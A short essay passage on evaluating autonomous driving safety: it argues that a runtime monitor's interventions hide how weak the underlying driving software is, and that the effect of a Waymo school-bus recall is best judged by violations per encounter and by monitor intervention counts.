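A monitor's successes are just as hard to see. Suppose one fleet's driving software would have entered 100 closed ramps, but a monitor stopped it 90 times. A second fleet has no monitor, and its software entered ten closed ramps. The public would learn of ten incidents in each case. The second fleet has the better controller but no protection when it fails, whereas the first has a poor controller and a monitor with 90 per cent coverage. A regulator would want to treat the two fleets differently, particularly before the software was retrained.

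A second case shows how hard it is to judge a repair from incidents alone. Waymo recalled its software in 2025 because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the regulator was questioning whether that recall had worked.

New incidents after a repair show that it was incomplete, but it may still have reduced the rate of violations. If the number of violations halves while the fleet's encounters with school buses double, the rate has fallen by three-quarters. School buses run much less in the summer holidays, so a drop in violations in July after a software update is poor evidence that the update worked. The company should instead compare the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus before and after the change. If the cars have a monitor, the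 company should also count its interventions, since fewer violations could come from better driving software or from a monitor that intervenes more often.
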